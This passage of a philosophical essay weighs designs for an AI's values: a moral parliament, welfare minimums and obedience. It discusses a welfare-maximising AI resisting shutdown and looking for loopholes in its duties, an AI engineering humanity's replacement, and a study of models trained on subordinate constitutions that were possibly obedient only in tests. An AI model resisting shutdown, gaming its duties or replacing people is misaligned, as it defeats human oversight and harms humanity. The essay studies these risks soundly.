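Suppose a designer gives utilitarianism 40 delegates, a theory of rights 35 and a theory of special ties 25. The utilitarian delegates care a little about the five patients and far more about distant galaxies, where they could create vast numbers of happy minds. The other delegates care a great deal about the young man and Ana, and much less about distant galaxies. The obvious deal gives the utilitarians most of the universe and leaves humans and their rights alone nearer home. This is a bargain among rival theories, whereas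 Bostrom's similar Milky Way preserve is an exception to a moral theory that the designer already accepts.

This result depends on how many delegates each theory has. If the AI studied moral philosophy and became 99% confident of utilitarianism, the other theories would share a single delegate, which could win very little. The designer could fix the original numbers permanently, but then the AI could not act on anything it learned about morality, even if it found good evidence for rights.

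Moral uncertainty can also support a simple ban without a moral parliament. Barrington notes that even someone fairly sure that absolute duties are a mistake might want an AI to have a few, for cases where breaking the duty would be very serious and the gain fairly small. The operation on the young man might be such a case, since it would save only four lives on net. Replacement is harder to rule out this way, because a utilitarian thinks the gain is astronomical.

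The parliament is for people who do not know whether the utilitarians or the defenders of rights are correct, so neither side's objection to making concessions counts against it on its own. The utilitarian can object that every concession means fewer happy lives, which is true if utilitarianism is true. The delegates for rights can object with equal force that each concession to the utilitarians risks a serious wrong.

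### A guaranteed minimum

A designer could let the AI maximise welfare once everyone has enough. Ruan proposes such thresholds, which are meant to protect people's control over their own lives as well as their comfort.

Such a guarantee protects everyone alive from being replaced. If each person must have at least 50 points of welfare for the rest of a natural lifespan, the AI can give super-beneficiaries only what is left over. But the guarantee does not cover people not yet born. The AI could keep us all comfortable, encourage us not to have children, and take over our share when the last of us died. To keep humanity in existence, the designer would also have to guarantee a minimum population.

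The transplant case shows a less obvious weakness. The young man falls below the minimum if the surgeon kills him, and the five patients fall below it if they die. An AI that tried to keep as many people as possible above the minimum would therefore kill him. It would also lock the door on Ana's son, since that leaves one person dead instead of two. The designer could instead forbid the AI to push anyone below the minimum. That would spare the young man, but it is a ban like Barrington's.

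Some people can't reach the minimum whatever anyone does. Suppose an incurably ill woman is at 40 points, and spending half the world's medical budget on her would raise her to 40.1. If the minimum takes absolute priority, the AI has to spend the money on her, unless others below the minimum could gain more from it. A sensible designer would limit this spending, but then gains elsewhere could outweigh her loss after all.

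The guarantee must also specify who gets it. Ruan begins with people and the planet, and allows that the theory's scope would need revising if there were good evidence that AI systems were sentient. If every digital mind then got the same guarantee as a human, an AI that could easily copy minds would have to limit the copying or run out of resources.

The utilitarian's reply is strongest here because the lost welfare is easy to calculate. If super-beneficiaries turn resources into welfare 1,000 times as efficiently as we do, each point of welfare that the guarantee secures for a human deprives them of 1,000 points. The person-affecting view can answer this only until super-beneficiaries exist.

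### Obeying people

The last option is to build an AI that does what certain people tell it and lets them correct it. Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* reports that Microsoft is pursuing something close to this. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has set up a team to build "humanist" superintelligence that is subordinate, controllable and designed to serve human interests.

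A welfare maximiser would usually resist being switched off, since it could do no more good afterwards. Researchers have tried to make an AI indifferent to whether anyone presses its off switch, but this is very hard to get right. Barrington thinks duties would work better. The AI could prefer to stay on, but have one duty not to interfere with the switch and another to shut down when someone presses it. The AI would still have a reason to look for loopholes in these duties, as it would with other duties.

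Obedience does not settle any of the three cases. An obedient AI would operate on the young man if the hospital's director ordered it to, and would replace humanity if the people in charge were utilitarians committed enough to order it. In the fire, Ana would tell the AI to leave her son's door open, while the strangers' families would tell it to lock the door, so it would need to know whose orders took priority.

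In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) tested how well obedience works in existing models. They gave language models extra training on one of three "constitutions", or written sets of principles: one describing a virtuous agent, one describing an agent subordinate to human authority, and one that was a general mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness. They then tested whether the models would endorse or adopt behaviour that would endanger humanity if a far more powerful AI behaved the same way. They also tested for more ordinary failings, such as abusive language, misinformation and illegal advice.

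Training a model to be subordinate reduced the dangerous behaviour, but made it easier for a user to deliberately get the model to do other harmful things. This is unsurprising, since a model that defers to people will also defer to those with bad intentions. The experiment is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which might be obedient only in tests.

A designer could combine obedience with bans, so that the AI follows orders unless they require it to kill. The young man would then be safe from the hospital's director, but not from anyone with authority to change the bans. If nobody had that authority, people could not correct a badly worded ban.

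Obedience also has drawbacks for a utilitarian. People have often treated animals badly, and an obedient AI would help them do it more efficiently. Keeping a superintelligence subordinate might also be bad for the AI if it could suffer, and a utilitarian would have to count that loss as fully as an equal loss to a human. Del Pinal and colleagues report a trade-off between making a model less dangerous to humanity and reinforcing the beliefs and dispositions that would be good for its own well-being.
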